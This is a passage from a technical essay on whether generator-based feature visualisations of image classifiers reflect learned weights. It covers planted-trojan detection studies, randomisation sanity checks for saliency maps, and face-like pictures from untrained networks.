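In the same paper, the researchers also checked finer features by comparing synthetic images for pairs of similar classes with the training photographs that most excited each unit. In both the synthetic and the real images, bullfrogs often had darker, rougher skin than tree frogs, and impalas had longer horns and yellower coats than hartebeests. Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable in both. The generator is the same for both classes in a pair, so it cannot account for the differences between them, which are much subtler than the effect of scrambling an image. However, the researchers compared only four pairs, again by eye.

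They also checked whether the generator was reproducing its training photographs. For each picture in a sample, they looked for the nearest training image of the same class, measuring distance between pixels and between activations at each of CaffeNet's eight layers. They found no evidence of copying. This makes it unlikely that the pictures are stored photographs, but a generator can still add grass to every picture of a mower without copying a particular photograph.

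The hidden units had no planted features to check against, so the researchers compared their pictures with the results of another method. That method slides an occluding patch over photographs and records where a unit's activation drops, and people then label the regions that matter. For hidden units of a network that classifies scenes, the two methods led to similar conclusions. In one case, DGN-AM suggested that a unit labelled as a detector of television screens also responded to the people on them, but without a known answer to check against, the generator could have added the people.

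The researchers also synthesised 160-frame videos for a network that recognises human activities, and the frames did not flow smoothly into one another. The generator could easily have caused the jumps, because it produces single images and does not model motion. The researchers followed up by shuffling the frames of a real video, and the network's classification hardly changed. This shows that the network barely uses frame order, which the synthetic videos could only suggest.

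### Under-trained and overfitted networks

Other controls varied how well the network being visualised had learned. Nguyen and colleagues trained a CaffeNet and visualised it every 10,000 steps. Over the first 200,000 steps, the pictures became clearer as accuracy rose. The pictures for "swimming trunks" also changed in content, from people against a blue ocean early on to mainly the garment by around 300,000 steps.

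This case resembles the lawn-mower question, but comparing two stages of training gives better evidence than a single picture. The generator stayed fixed, so a change in the unit must have removed the sea. The natural interpretation is that the unit relied first on water and later on cloth. But it may have mildly disfavoured water all along. Outputs usually grow during training, which would have the same effect as raising the guidance strength, so a preference too weak to overcome the prior at first could do so later. Scoring real photographs of swimming trunks on beaches and in shops at both stages would show which explanation is right.

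They also trained two networks on a fraction of ImageNet until they classified every training image correctly.

| Share of ImageNet used | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 20.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 31.5% |
| 100% | 79.5% | 57.4% |

All three networks had the same number of training updates. The pictures from the two overfitted networks were recognisable but worse than those from the fully trained one. Nguyen and colleagues infer that picture quality rises with validation accuracy to some extent. However, units for the classes with the lowest accuracy had pictures as good as those for the classes with the highest, so the relation does not hold for individual classes. The researchers suggest that the low scores come from near-duplicate classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which the network cannot tell apart even if it has learned good features for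 both.

The 10% network's accuracy of 20.2% is about 200 times that of random guessing among 1,000 classes, so the network had learned a great deal that a picture could show. Its recognisable pictures therefore do not show that the generator makes anything look good. The controls do not include a network that had learned nothing, such as one whose learned weights have been replaced with random ones.

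### A generator built from the explained network's features

DGN-AM's codes are values of CaffeNet's own layer fc6, so the generator and a CaffeNet class output are related before the search begins. CaffeNet computes its class outputs from the fc6 values alone, so two images with the same fc6 values have the same class outputs, however different they look. Because an image has far more values than fc6, many images will usually have the same fc6 values, or nearly the same. The generator's training alone determines which of these images appears in the visualisation. A DGN-AM picture of a CaffeNet class is in effect a reconstruction of an fc6 pattern that excites the class unit, with the generator filling in whatever fc6 discards.

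The arrangement also has an advantage, because the search adjusts the same quantities that the later layers use and so avoids changes that don't affect them. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues compare the generator to a general "painter" that works from a description, and hope that it will faithfully portray what a network has learned, whether or not people can recognise it. Here the description consists of CaffeNet's own features, so the generator will naturally work best with CaffeNet.

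The results for other networks agree with this. The same generator worked well for a network with the similar AlexNet architecture, trained to recognise 205 kinds of places in the MIT Places dataset, so training on different photographs did not matter much. The generator produced less sharp pictures for the activity-recognition network, a heavily modified CaffeNet.

The poorer pictures of GoogLeNet and the ResNet fit the same pattern, but Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was a mismatch with the generator or gradients that degrade with depth, because the network least like CaffeNet is also the deepest. A generator trained to invert the ResNet's features would help, since much better pictures would mean that depth was not the main problem. The researchers thought that training a new generator for every network would take too many resources.

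The planted-feature networks fall between these cases. They shared CaffeNet's architecture but had new weights, and the generator's codes came from a CaffeNet that had never learned to recognise shuffled or recoloured images. The alterations in the pictures therefore cannot have come from the generator, which makes the positive result more convincing. But the test used the architecture on which the generator works best, so it does not show that the same alterations would appear in visualisations of a ResNet's units.

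### Smaller anomalies

Later researchers planted subtler features and used a measurement instead of judging by eye. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, collected 24 ResNet-50 networks with known abnormalities and trained 12 normal ones that differed only in their random seeds. They tested five explanation methods. Four highlight the parts of a photograph that matter for the output. The fifth, called Caricatures, is a feature visualisation method that doesn't use a generator. It takes the activations that a photograph causes at some layer and searches for a new image that exaggerates them.

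For each of 50 photographs, the abnormal network's score was the distance between its visualisation and those of the normal networks, divided by the typical distance among the normal networks. Distance was an automatic estimate of how different two images look to people. A method detected an abnormal network if the network's average score was higher than that of every normal network.

Caricatures detected all ten networks whose training had changed them drastically, for example by adding heavy noise to every image. Among the 14 subtler cases, it detected all six networks with a backdoor (a planted pattern that makes the network misclassify any image containing it), but only one of the four trained on images with the class number printed in a corner. It missed all three networks that had never seen one of the classes. None of the five methods detected the network trained on photographs with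 blurred faces. The blurring lowered that network's overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, though it had a large effect on some classes, such as harmonicas. In the DGN-AM experiment, where the blur covered the whole image, it was easy to see.

Detecting that a network is abnormal is also easier than showing how it is abnormal. Denain and Steinhardt checked whether images that trigger the abnormal behaviour get higher anomaly scores than other images, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. For the backdoored networks, Caricatures scored between 69% and 93% at the deepest layer tested and between 37% and 52% at the earliest. So these visualisations differed from normal ones even for photographs without the trigger, and a viewer who noticed the difference would often have had little idea of the cause.

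### Planted triggers and a multiple-choice quiz

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compared methods with and without a generator on the same planted features. They implanted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is an association between a trigger and a wrong class, planted by tampering with the training data. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that makes the network output "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as an elephant-skin texture that makes it output "ice cream". Four were everyday objects, such as a fork. The researchers relabelled photographs that happened to contain a fork as "cicada". After training, the patches worked on 92% to 98% of validation images and the styles on 82% to 100%, but the objects on only 31% to 43%.

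For each method and trojan, 100 people looked at ten pictures and picked the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The table shows the average share of correct answers over the four triggers of each type, for five of the nine methods.

| What the search adjusts | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, through its frequencies | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
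| Whole image, through a small pattern-drawing network | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch, through its pixels | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Adversarial patch, through a generator's internal values | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Adversarial patch, by retraining the generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |

The first two rows show ordinary activation maximisation of the class output. The pattern-drawing network in the second row computes colours from pixel positions and has never been trained on photographs, so it is not a learned prior. The methods in the other three rows search for a small patch that makes the classifier choose the target class when pasted into unrelated photographs.

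The fairest comparison for the generator is between the third and fourth rows, where the aim is nearly the same and the main difference is whether a generator draws the patch. The generator made little difference for planted patches, but it raised the score for everyday objects from 25% to 80%. That gain came from the apple, the sandwich and the donut, since 90% of people already identified the fork without a generator, compared with 98% with one. Only 3% identified the sandwich from the pixel-based patches, compared with 99% from the generator's. Since the researchers knew that a sandwich was the trigger, we can be confident that it came from the network and that the generator made it recognisable.

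The generator helped most when the trigger was something that appears in photographs. The pattern-drawing network did better than both generator-based methods on the smiley emoji (97% against 62% and 71%) and the green star (73% against 37% and 16%). With four triggers of each type, this is only a tendency, and the clownfish and strawberry patches do not follow it. But it is what one would expect if a learned prior makes natural features easier to see and artificial ones harder.

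Some scores were far below chance. Only one person in 100 found the fork in the pictures from the retrained generator. If people had been guessing evenly among eight options, a score that low would occur about once in 40,000 surveys. The pictures must have resembled one of the wrong answers, and would have misled a viewer without the answer key. Methods without a generator also failed in this way. The pattern-drawing network scored 1% on the strawberry.

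The quiz is of limited use for attribution because a picture of a sandwich on a wooden table does as well as a picture of a sandwich alone, provided that no wrong option mentions tables. The scores therefore measure how often a planted feature is missing or mistaken for something else, but give almost no information about what a generator adds around it. Casper and colleagues add that trojans tend to be strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than finding a flaw that arose by accident.

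None of the nine methods helped people much with styles, whereas in the DGN-AM experiment blur and permuted colours, also properties of the whole image, were clearly visible. The difference is probably due to how much of the unit's behaviour the feature accounts for. The blurred cardoon had its own output, and every one of its training images was blurred. The elephant-skin texture shared an output with ordinary ice cream, and the researchers applied it to only one training image in 3,000. A small patch may also be a poor way to show a style that normally covers the whole image.

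### Four secret triggers

The same network contained four further object triggers that its makers kept secret for a competition. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* states that entrants could use any means to identify the triggers but had only one guess for each. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the triggers were a spoon (which led to the label "lawn mower"), a carrot ("drum"), a chair ("coho salmon") and a potted plant ("punching bag").

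Five teams entered this part. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow deliberately used very weak priors to avoid sensible-looking content that the network had not learned. They found three of the four triggers and mistook the potted plant for a Christmas tree. Moore and colleagues searched for a trigger with gradients, had a vision-language model describe the result, and then had a diffusion model redraw it from the image and the description. Their pictures were the most realistic in the competition. They also found three triggers, but guessed "basket" for the carrot. In a pipeline like theirs, an error in the description can produce a convincing picture of the wrong object, so the rough image from the first stage is worth keeping for comparison.

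Tagade and Rumbelow also noticed that maximising a class output tends to bring out the strong, natural features of the class and hide the planted one. They changed their objective to counter this, with partial success. A visualisation of the lawn-mower output can therefore accurately show a mower but fail to show that a spoon also activates that output, whether the prior is weak or strong.

Two entries found all four triggers. Yun and colleagues used an improved version of the method in the last row of the table. They retrained a generator to draw patches that fool the network, and they also set a new record on the original 12 trojans. Angus Nicolson's method translates words into directions in the network's activations and measures how strongly each direction affects a class, without producing any images. The two approaches have little in common except that both used a second classifier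 without the trojans. Nicolson ranked words by how much more they affected the tampered network than the clean one, and Yun and colleagues looked for classes that only the tampered network confused.

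## Randomising the weights of the explained network

The control missing from the DGN-AM experiments comes from research on saliency maps, which show how much each pixel of a photograph mattered to one of a network's outputs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and recomputed the maps. If a map stays the same, it carries no information about what the network learned.

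### Saliency maps from random networks

The simplest saliency map is an image of ∂s/∂x, the gradient that activation maximisation ascends. Guided backpropagation, a variant, produces cleaner maps. Many networks contain ReLUs, steps that set negative values to zero. When the gradient travels back through a ReLU, guided backpropagation also sets the gradient's negative values to zero. The resulting maps trace the outlines of objects. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that they look much like the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that marks abrupt changes in brightness without using a trained network.

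The researchers randomised weights in three ways. Full randomisation replaces all the weights at once. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works down, randomising one more block of layers at each stage. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. Single-layer randomisation replaces the weights of one layer and leaves the others as trained, to show which layers a map depends on.

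In a companion test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so a picture of a boot might be labelled "shirt". These networks memorised over 95% of their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a map looks the same for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, it does not depend on the relation between images and labels.

They compared maps by rank correlation, which is high when the pixels have a similar order of importance in both maps. They computed it both with and without the signs of the values. For ImageNet photographs they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, and a measure based on the directions of edges. As a baseline for unrelated maps, they compared real maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all the averages were within 0.005 of zero.

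Randomising the weights substantially changed the plain gradient and GradCAM, a coarser map computed from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation hardly changed at any stage, and neither did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by GradCAM. For a network that estimated a patient's age from an X-ray of the bones, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a copy with completely random weights. Training on shuffled labels did change guided backpropagation, but the maps still marked plausible parts of a handwritten digit.

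Two other methods, gradient × input and integrated gradients, gave mixed results. The first multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and the second does much the same with a gradient averaged over faded versions of the photograph. In both, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had random weights. The correlation without signs stayed high, but the correlation with signs fell to zero almost immediately. The photograph is one factor in the product, so its outlines remain visible even when the gradient changes.

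The architecture is part of the explanation. In a one-layer convolutional network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby filter positions are active. These positions behave alike in a flat area and differently at an edge, so edges show up in the map even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues therefore describe the architecture itself as a prior.

### The same test for visualisations

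A visualisation's generator supplies natural-looking content whatever score the generator receives, even though there is no input photograph to preserve. A researcher could adapt the test to visualisations as follows.

1. Choose several units, say 20, and ten random seeds. Fix the generator, the optimiser, the number of steps and the guidance strength.
2. Make a picture for each unit and seed with the trained network, which gives 200 pictures.
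3. Randomise the top layer and make all 200 again with the same seeds. Continue down the network until no learned weights remain.
4. Repeat the cascade with other random weights, since one draw may be unusual.
5. Compare the sets of pictures.

For a hidden unit, the cascade has to start at the unit's own layer, because the layers above have no effect on its score. The generator's weights stay fixed throughout, even in DGN-AM, where the generator was trained to invert a layer of CaffeNet. For a sparse autoencoder feature, the simplest choice is to keep its direction fixed, since a new autoencoder trained on the randomised network would produce features with no counterparts among the old ones.

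The researcher also has to repeat any earlier step that used the unit. DiG-IN chooses its starting text from photographs that excite the neuron. If the text for a lawn-mower neuron stays the same after randomisation, the diffusion model may draw a mower because the text mentions one, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the learned weights do not matter.

After full randomisation, the pictures will probably still look like photographs, because the generator produces photograph-like images for almost any score, and even without one. Their realism comes from the generator both before and after randomisation, so it does not indicate a failure. The test should check whether the content changes with the unit and its weights, and by more than it changes from one seed to the next.

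Answering this question requires three average distances between pairs of pictures. The two pictures in each pair are made with different seeds so that the distances are comparable. The seed distance is between pictures of the same unit. The unit distance is between pictures of different units in the same network. The randomisation distance is between pictures of one unit before and after its weights change.

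| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| In the trained network, the unit distance is no larger than the seed distance | The pictures show nothing specific to the unit |
| Trained units differ, but the randomisation distance is no larger than the seed distance | Something other than the learned weights distinguishes the units, such as a starting text |
| Pictures change after randomisation, and the randomised units no longer differ from one another | The randomised scores have little influence, perhaps only because they are weak |
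| Pictures change after randomisation, and the randomised units still differ from one another | The pictures follow the score, and the learned weights affect them |

The units of a random network may consistently favour different pictures, because the network still computes a definite function of the image. An untrained AlexNet can even yield pictures that resemble faces. A difference between units is therefore not enough to show learning. Comparing a unit with its randomised version tests the effect of the learned weights.

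A simpler statistic to report is the fraction of the 200 pictures whose most similar picture among the other 199 belongs to the same unit. The fraction expected by chance is 9 in 199, or about 4.5%. Similarity should be measured with a network other than the explained one, and should reflect content more than sharpness or colour balance, which the generator largely determines.

### Why the scores need rescaling

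In the tilted distribution, q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x))/Z, the score s(x) appears only multiplied by the guidance strength β, so dividing every score by 100 has the same effect as dividing β by 100. Adding a constant to every score has no effect, because it cancels in Z. The effect of guidance therefore depends on how much the score varies from image to image, and random weights can greatly reduce that variation.

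For example, Adebayo and colleagues drew the random weights for their small digit classifier with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each output of its last layer is a weighted sum of 1,024 values. With weights this small, the sum is typically about a third as large as one of those values (0.01 × √1,024 ≈ 0.32). After several such layers, the score is almost constant. The generator then runs almost unguided, even though the nominal guidance strength is unchanged.

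In the four-picture example, the trained unit scored either dog picture 2, grass alone 0 and stripes 4. Suppose the randomised unit scores the dog on grass 0.01, the dog on white 0, grass alone 0.04 and stripes 0.02.

| Picture | Prior p | Trained unit, β = 1 | Randomised unit, β = 1 | Randomised unit, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 50% | 47% | 50% | 16% |
| Grass alone | 30% | 4% | 31% | 79% |
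| Dog on white | 15% | 14% | 15% | 2% |
| Stripes | 5% | 35% | 5% | 3% |

Without rescaling, the randomised unit's samples are almost the same as the prior's. The pictures have changed, so a researcher might record a pass, but the comparison is in effect between guided and unguided generation. The last column shows that the randomised unit does have a preference, for grass alone, which its small scores had hidden.

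That column uses the guidance strength β′ = β · σ/σ′, where σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the trained and randomised units' scores over the same batch of unguided pictures. In the example, σ is 1.07 and σ′ is 0.015, so β′ is about 71. For a search with a penalty, the same correction multiplies the penalty's weight λ by σ′/σ. A researcher could instead choose β′ to keep the divergence from the prior the same.

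Neither correction is perfect. Two units with the same spread on ordinary pictures may behave differently on extreme ones, which matter most under strong guidance. A hidden unit with random weights may also return zero for every unguided picture. Its value before the ReLU is then a better score, because its output after the ReLU has no spread to rescale.

### A cascade on a photograph of a bird

The closest published example is in *Feature Accentuation* (2024), by Chris Hamblin and colleagues. Their method starts from a photograph and exaggerates the parts that activate a chosen unit. It uses gradient ascent to raise the unit's score, with a penalty that keeps the image close to the original. The penalty is λ times the distance between the two images' activations, usually at an early layer of the explained network. At each step, the method adjusts the image's frequency components and applies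 random crops and noise.

Hamblin and colleagues applied cascading randomisation with the photograph of a junco, a small bird, that Adebayo and colleagues had used. They targeted the outputs for the four bird classes that the photograph excited most in the trained network, and kept λ at 0.1. With the trained network, the image moved towards whichever bird they targeted. After they randomised some layers, it moved towards what they call seemingly random targets. After they randomised more, the penalty tended to dominate and the image stopped changing.

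The middle stages are good evidence that the exaggerations depend on learned weights. The final stages are much less informative. An unchanged junco shows that the score had become too weak to overcome the penalty, as expected with random weights and a fixed λ. The final stages alone cannot show whether the random network's score favours no particular changes to the image or is just too weak to produce them.

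The same paper provides what a fairer version would need. Hamblin and colleagues passed 50 images through two trained networks, InceptionV1 and VGG11, and varied λ from one millionth to one million. The range of λ in which the strength of the exaggeration changed visibly differed considerably between the networks but little between images. A randomised network therefore probably needs its own λ. They also suggest a way to find it automatically, by measuring how far the image moves at very small and very large λ and choosing a value that gives a distance in between. Doing this at each stage of the cascade would keep the penalty from dominating because of an unsuitable λ.

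If the penalty uses the explained network's own activations, randomisation changes the penalty as well as the score once the cascade reaches the layer where the penalty measures distance. An external generator avoids this problem because it stays the same at every stage.

The prior in this example is not a generator, which Hamblin and colleagues present as an advantage because it makes the explanations "exclusively attributable to the scrutinized model". That goes too far, because the starting photograph, the penalty and the choice of frequencies also shape the picture. Their result is little evidence of how a generator would behave. When the score loses its influence here, what remains is the original photograph, which anyone can recognise, whereas a generator would leave a new and plausible picture that a viewer could mistake for an explanation.

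### Attempts that involve a generator

Nobody appears to have published this test for unit visualisations with a generative adversarial network (GAN) or a diffusion model as the prior. A GAN's generator, like DGN-AM's, is trained against a discriminator. The nearest case is an experiment in *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (Szabó, Katona and colleagues, 2020), which used StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates realistic faces, to visualise a network trained on celebrity portraits. The search started at the centre of StyleGAN2's codes, with a penalty for moving away from it.

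They took one channel in the top convolutional layer and reversed the signs of its largest weights, from none up to 39. Most of these changes made no meaningful difference to the face, but some changed it significantly. Towards the end of the series, the search could no longer leave its starting point, so the picture was the generator's default face, which presumably looked as human as any other.

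Unlike a randomisation test, reversing a channel's largest weights inverts some of its strongest preferences but leaves the learned features in the layers below intact. Szabó and colleagues also changed only one channel. The long run of nearly unchanged faces might mean that those weights matter little for faces, or that the generator obscured their effect. Visualising other channels and rescaling the scores would help distinguish these explanations.

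The repeated runs are useful for judging differences between seeds. StyleGAN2 draws fresh noise at each step, and the runs gave similar but not identical faces. However, all runs started from the same code, so they probably understate the real variation. Some features that recurred across runs, such as the person's gender, could still be products of the search, because they may come from anything the runs have in common, including their starting point.

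Research on counterfactual images has come closer to running this test with diffusion priors. A counterfactual is a photograph edited just enough to change a classifier's decision. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) includes a random classifier among the networks it explains, with the hypothesis that this classifier produces no meaningful changes. This criterion is sensible for an edit because the original photograph shows what no change looks like. A visualisation that starts from noise has no original, so it needs the prior-only baseline for comparison.

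Some methods also use more than one trained classifier to produce the image. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) use a second classifier trained to resist adversarial changes to keep their edits meaningful. If a researcher randomised only the explained classifier, the second one might still put recognisable objects into the image. A baseline for such a method has to keep the second classifier and remove only the explained one.

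### What survives when the top layers are random

The saliency test has attracted several criticisms, most of which are relevant to visualisations too. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began with a conflict between the randomisation test and another way of judging maps, in which they blurred the 30 regions of a photograph that a map marked as most important and measured how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation had failed the randomisation test and the plain gradient had passed it, but guided backpropagation did substantially better on the blurring test. Blurred photographs are unnatural, so this test is imperfect too, but the reversal needs an explanation.

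Part of the reason is that a cascade leaves the lower layers intact for most of its length. If these layers don't respond to a patch of sky, the output won't either, whatever the weights above. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are at least ten times as large and raise the next neuron's value. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the group with smaller activations has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more under random weights. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, its class outputs still correlated with the originals, so an accurate map should have stayed similar.

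When a cascade randomises the network from the top down, visualisations from its early stages are the hardest to interpret. A network with a random top layer still has learned detectors for fur, eyes and wheels below it, and a random mixture of these may well favour pictures of animals or vehicles. An animal in the visualisation would then come partly from learned weights, even though the class unit is random. A researcher can rule this out only after randomising everything below the unit. Randomising from the bottom up removes the learned features at the start, which makes the early stages easier to interpret.

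Binder and colleagues' other main objection is that the test rewards noise. SSIM depends partly on how two maps vary together, and unrelated noise maps don't, so a method that returned fresh noise every time would score very well. Gradients in deep networks behave somewhat like noise, which helps explain why gradient maps did so well. A visualisation method could benefit similarly if its search were unstable. Even with a fixed seed, a tiny, irrelevant change in the weights might make it produce a completely different picture. Comparing the randomisation distance with the seed distance guards against this, since an unstable method will usually have a large seed distance too.

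They accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but advise using the test only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. The same advice makes sense for generators, because one that draws a wide variety of scenes will tend to give larger distances than one that draws only faces, without describing the unit any better.

The result can also depend on how the outputs are compared. Binder and colleagues recount an argument by Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly that integrated gradients passes the cascading randomisation test if the comparison keeps the signs of the values. Adebayo and colleagues' signed correlations agree with this. Similarly, a measure of a visualisation's overall appearance might miss a change from one breed of dog to another if the lighting and composition stayed the same.

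### Dependence on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some maps stay similar after randomisation because of the images, not the method. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each image contains only one digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random one may too, because the image contains nothing else. Similar maps from the two networks are then not evidence against the method. In causal terms, the task confounds the comparison because it affects both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests it on.

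They designed tasks in which the relevant part of the image was known and unlikely to stand out to a random network. In one, they joined two ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled the pair by whichever picture came from a particular group of five classes. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on such pairs until it reached about 77% accuracy. In their examples, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted only the picture that determined the label. With a random network, both methods highlighted both pictures, so guided backpropagation passed the test.

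This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on learned weights, but the practical problem remains. If the map for an ordinary classifier would look the same with random weights, it gives no information specific to that classifier, even if it happens to mark the right pixels. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

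They put digits and simple shapes into the same images and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. One could test a generator by using it to visualise the outputs of two such networks. The networks would be trained on the same images with different labels, so any systematic difference between the pictures would have to come from what the networks learned to use. Scores would also be on similar scales, since both networks are fully trained. Shuffled labels have the same advantage. If the "lawn mower" label were assigned to random photographs, a unit's training on it would not lead it to favour mowers, and a mower in its picture would count against the method.

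### Later versions of the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) responded to the criticisms with two revised tests. One averages the maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of each photograph before comparing the averages. This modestly reduced the advantage of gradient methods. The largest gap in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 for one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 for another. For visualisations, the equivalent is to compare sets of pictures from many seeds, as in the procedure above.

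The other test abandons similarity altogether. It measures how evenly the values in a map spread over their range, by their entropy, and compares the trained network with a fully randomised one:

(entropy after randomisation − entropy before) / entropy before

A positive result counts as a pass, on the reasoning that a random network should give a less orderly map. None of the ten methods did best on every task. This version of the test does not transfer well to generators, because the generator supplies the order and a picture of a random unit may be as orderly as a picture of a trained one. The entropy could also stay the same whether or not the subject of the picture had changed, for example from a mower to a teapot.

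Hedström and colleagues also recommend randomising the layers from the bottom up or comparing only the trained and fully random networks. Researchers still use the basic test in several forms. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies it from the top down, from the bottom up and one layer at a time, and reports that the maps lost their structure as soon as the first layer was randomised.

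### What a pass proves

If randomising the weights changes the pictures by more than changing the seed does, and the guidance is equally strong before and after, then the pictures depend on the learned weights. This rules out the worst case, in which the generator would draw the same things for any network. The test does not show whether the pictures describe the unit correctly, or which parts of a picture the unit is responsible for, since randomising the weights would remove the mower and the lawn together.

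A program that mistakenly always visualises the unit next to the one requested would pass every version of the test, because its pictures depend on learned weights, differ from unit to unit and change completely after randomisation. Yet every picture would have the wrong label. A program that minimised the score instead of maximising it would also pass, although its pictures would show what activates the unit least.

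## Face-like pictures from an untrained network

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, visualised units of an AlexNet with random weights and obtained pictures that looked like faces. The generator had learned from ImageNet photographs, some of which show faces. The study's control experiments show that the generator cannot be the only source of the faces, although it may have made the pictures more face-like than the units' responses justify.

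The researchers were studying the brain. Monkeys and people have neurons that respond more to faces than to other objects, and neuroscientists disagree about whether these neurons need visual experience to develop. An untrained network lets them test what random wiring can do without experience.

### Finding units that prefer faces

Baek and colleagues kept only AlexNet's five convolutional layers and drew new weights from a Gaussian distribution. They counted each filter at each position as a separate unit, which gives the last convolutional layer 43,264 units. They recorded the responses to greyscale images of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, 200 of each, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to every other class, with p < 0.001 for each comparison. Over 100 random networks, they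 found 250 ± 63 such units per network, or about 0.6% of the layer.

Chance differences between the image samples cannot explain that number. If no unit in the layer had a real preference, about 22 would still favour faces at this threshold in a single comparison, and a face-selective unit has to pass every comparison. But the preference can be modest, since with 200 images per class, a unit can pass if a random face excites it more than a random flower about 60% of the time.

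The preference carried over to four sets of faces that the researchers had not used to choose the units, including 50 computer-generated faces. The units also responded less to images that keep the texture of a face but break up its layout, which suggests that they respond to the arrangement of the whole face. They responded less to scrambled faces too, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had used scrambled faces to choose the units.

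Nobody appears to have repeated the visualisations or published a reply about them. The closest thing to a failed replication is a study of the selectivity itself by Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*. They examined 20 untrained networks of four architectures, including AlexNet. None met their much stricter threshold (p of about 10⁻¹¹) across faces, bodies and scenes. At a looser threshold (p of about 0.003), they found selective units, but the selectivity did not consistently carry over to new images. They conclude that training is essential. They used other object categories and their own method of choosing layers, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

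Whether a unit counts as face-selective can also depend on the test. *Selective Is Selective, or Not* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compared four common measures of face selectivity, including the kind that Baek and colleagues used. From the middle layers onwards, the measures agreed less in an untrained network than in a trained one. The earlier *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020) did find face-selective units in an AlexNet with shuffled weights, but it comes from the same group as the Baek study. The evidence that some random units prefer faces is therefore reasonable but disputed, and a vivid face in a picture could make a slight preference look strong.

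### Evolving a picture for each unit

The generator-based method was XDream, which Xiao and Kreiman (2020) describe and test. It was designed for experiments on living neurons, where no gradient is available, so it improves images by trial and error. Its generators come from the same family as DGN-AM's.

To run the search, Baek and colleagues drew random latent codes of 1,000 values each, had the generator turn them into images, and recorded the unit's response to each image. In each round of 50 codes, the algorithm kept unchanged the five with the highest responses. It made the other 45 by recombining pairs of codes and then giving each value a 1% chance of being replaced by a new random number. After 100 rounds, or up to 5,000 images, it returned the unit's preferred picture.

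They visualised 465 face-selective units this way. These probably came from a single network, since the paper compares them with all 43,264 units of one layer. If so, that network's count was more than three standard deviations above the average.

The evolved pictures excited the units more than images of faces did. The paper's p-value implies that a randomly chosen response to an evolved picture exceeds a randomly chosen response to faces about 94% of the time. This shows that the search worked, but not that the face caused the response. XDream's pictures often excite units more than natural images do. For example, Xiao and Kreiman evolved a picture that activated the goldfish output of a trained CaffeNet to 72.4, while the best of more than 1.4 million ImageNet images reached 40.6. The unit may be responding to textures or contrasts in the evolved picture rather than to the face. One could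 check by cutting the picture into pieces, rearranging them and measuring how far the response falls.

### Selection and the viewer's eye

Even if the unit and the generator both contributed, two further influences could make the pictures look like faces. One is the selection of units. Suppose a unit adds up the brightness of 100 image patches, each multiplied by a random weight. Among patterns of equal contrast, the one that excites the unit most is its own set of weights. The correlation between this pattern and a fixed face template averages zero across all such units, but about 0.28 among the 0.6% that respond most to the template. Picking units by their response to faces therefore produces somewhat face-like pictures, even with random weights and no generator.

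These pictures would correctly show that the chosen units respond to the template. But the units were chosen for preferring faces, so a face in their pictures only confirms that preference. It is not evidence that random networks have a special tendency towards faces. The same analysis included more units selective for horns (772) than for faces. When Baek and colleagues tested random networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they found selective units for 39 classes, with more units for classes that have simple, distinctive layouts. A face may have such a layout, with dark patches in regular places on a lighter oval.

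People also see faces readily. In *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception*, six observers rated how closely patterns of noise resembled a face. They gave the lowest ratings to noise without symmetry and the highest to noise with left-right symmetry and a pair of "eyes" side by side, though all the noise images scored far below realistic faces. Someone who knows that a picture belongs to a "face unit" may be even more inclined to see a face in it.

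### Pictures made from blobs

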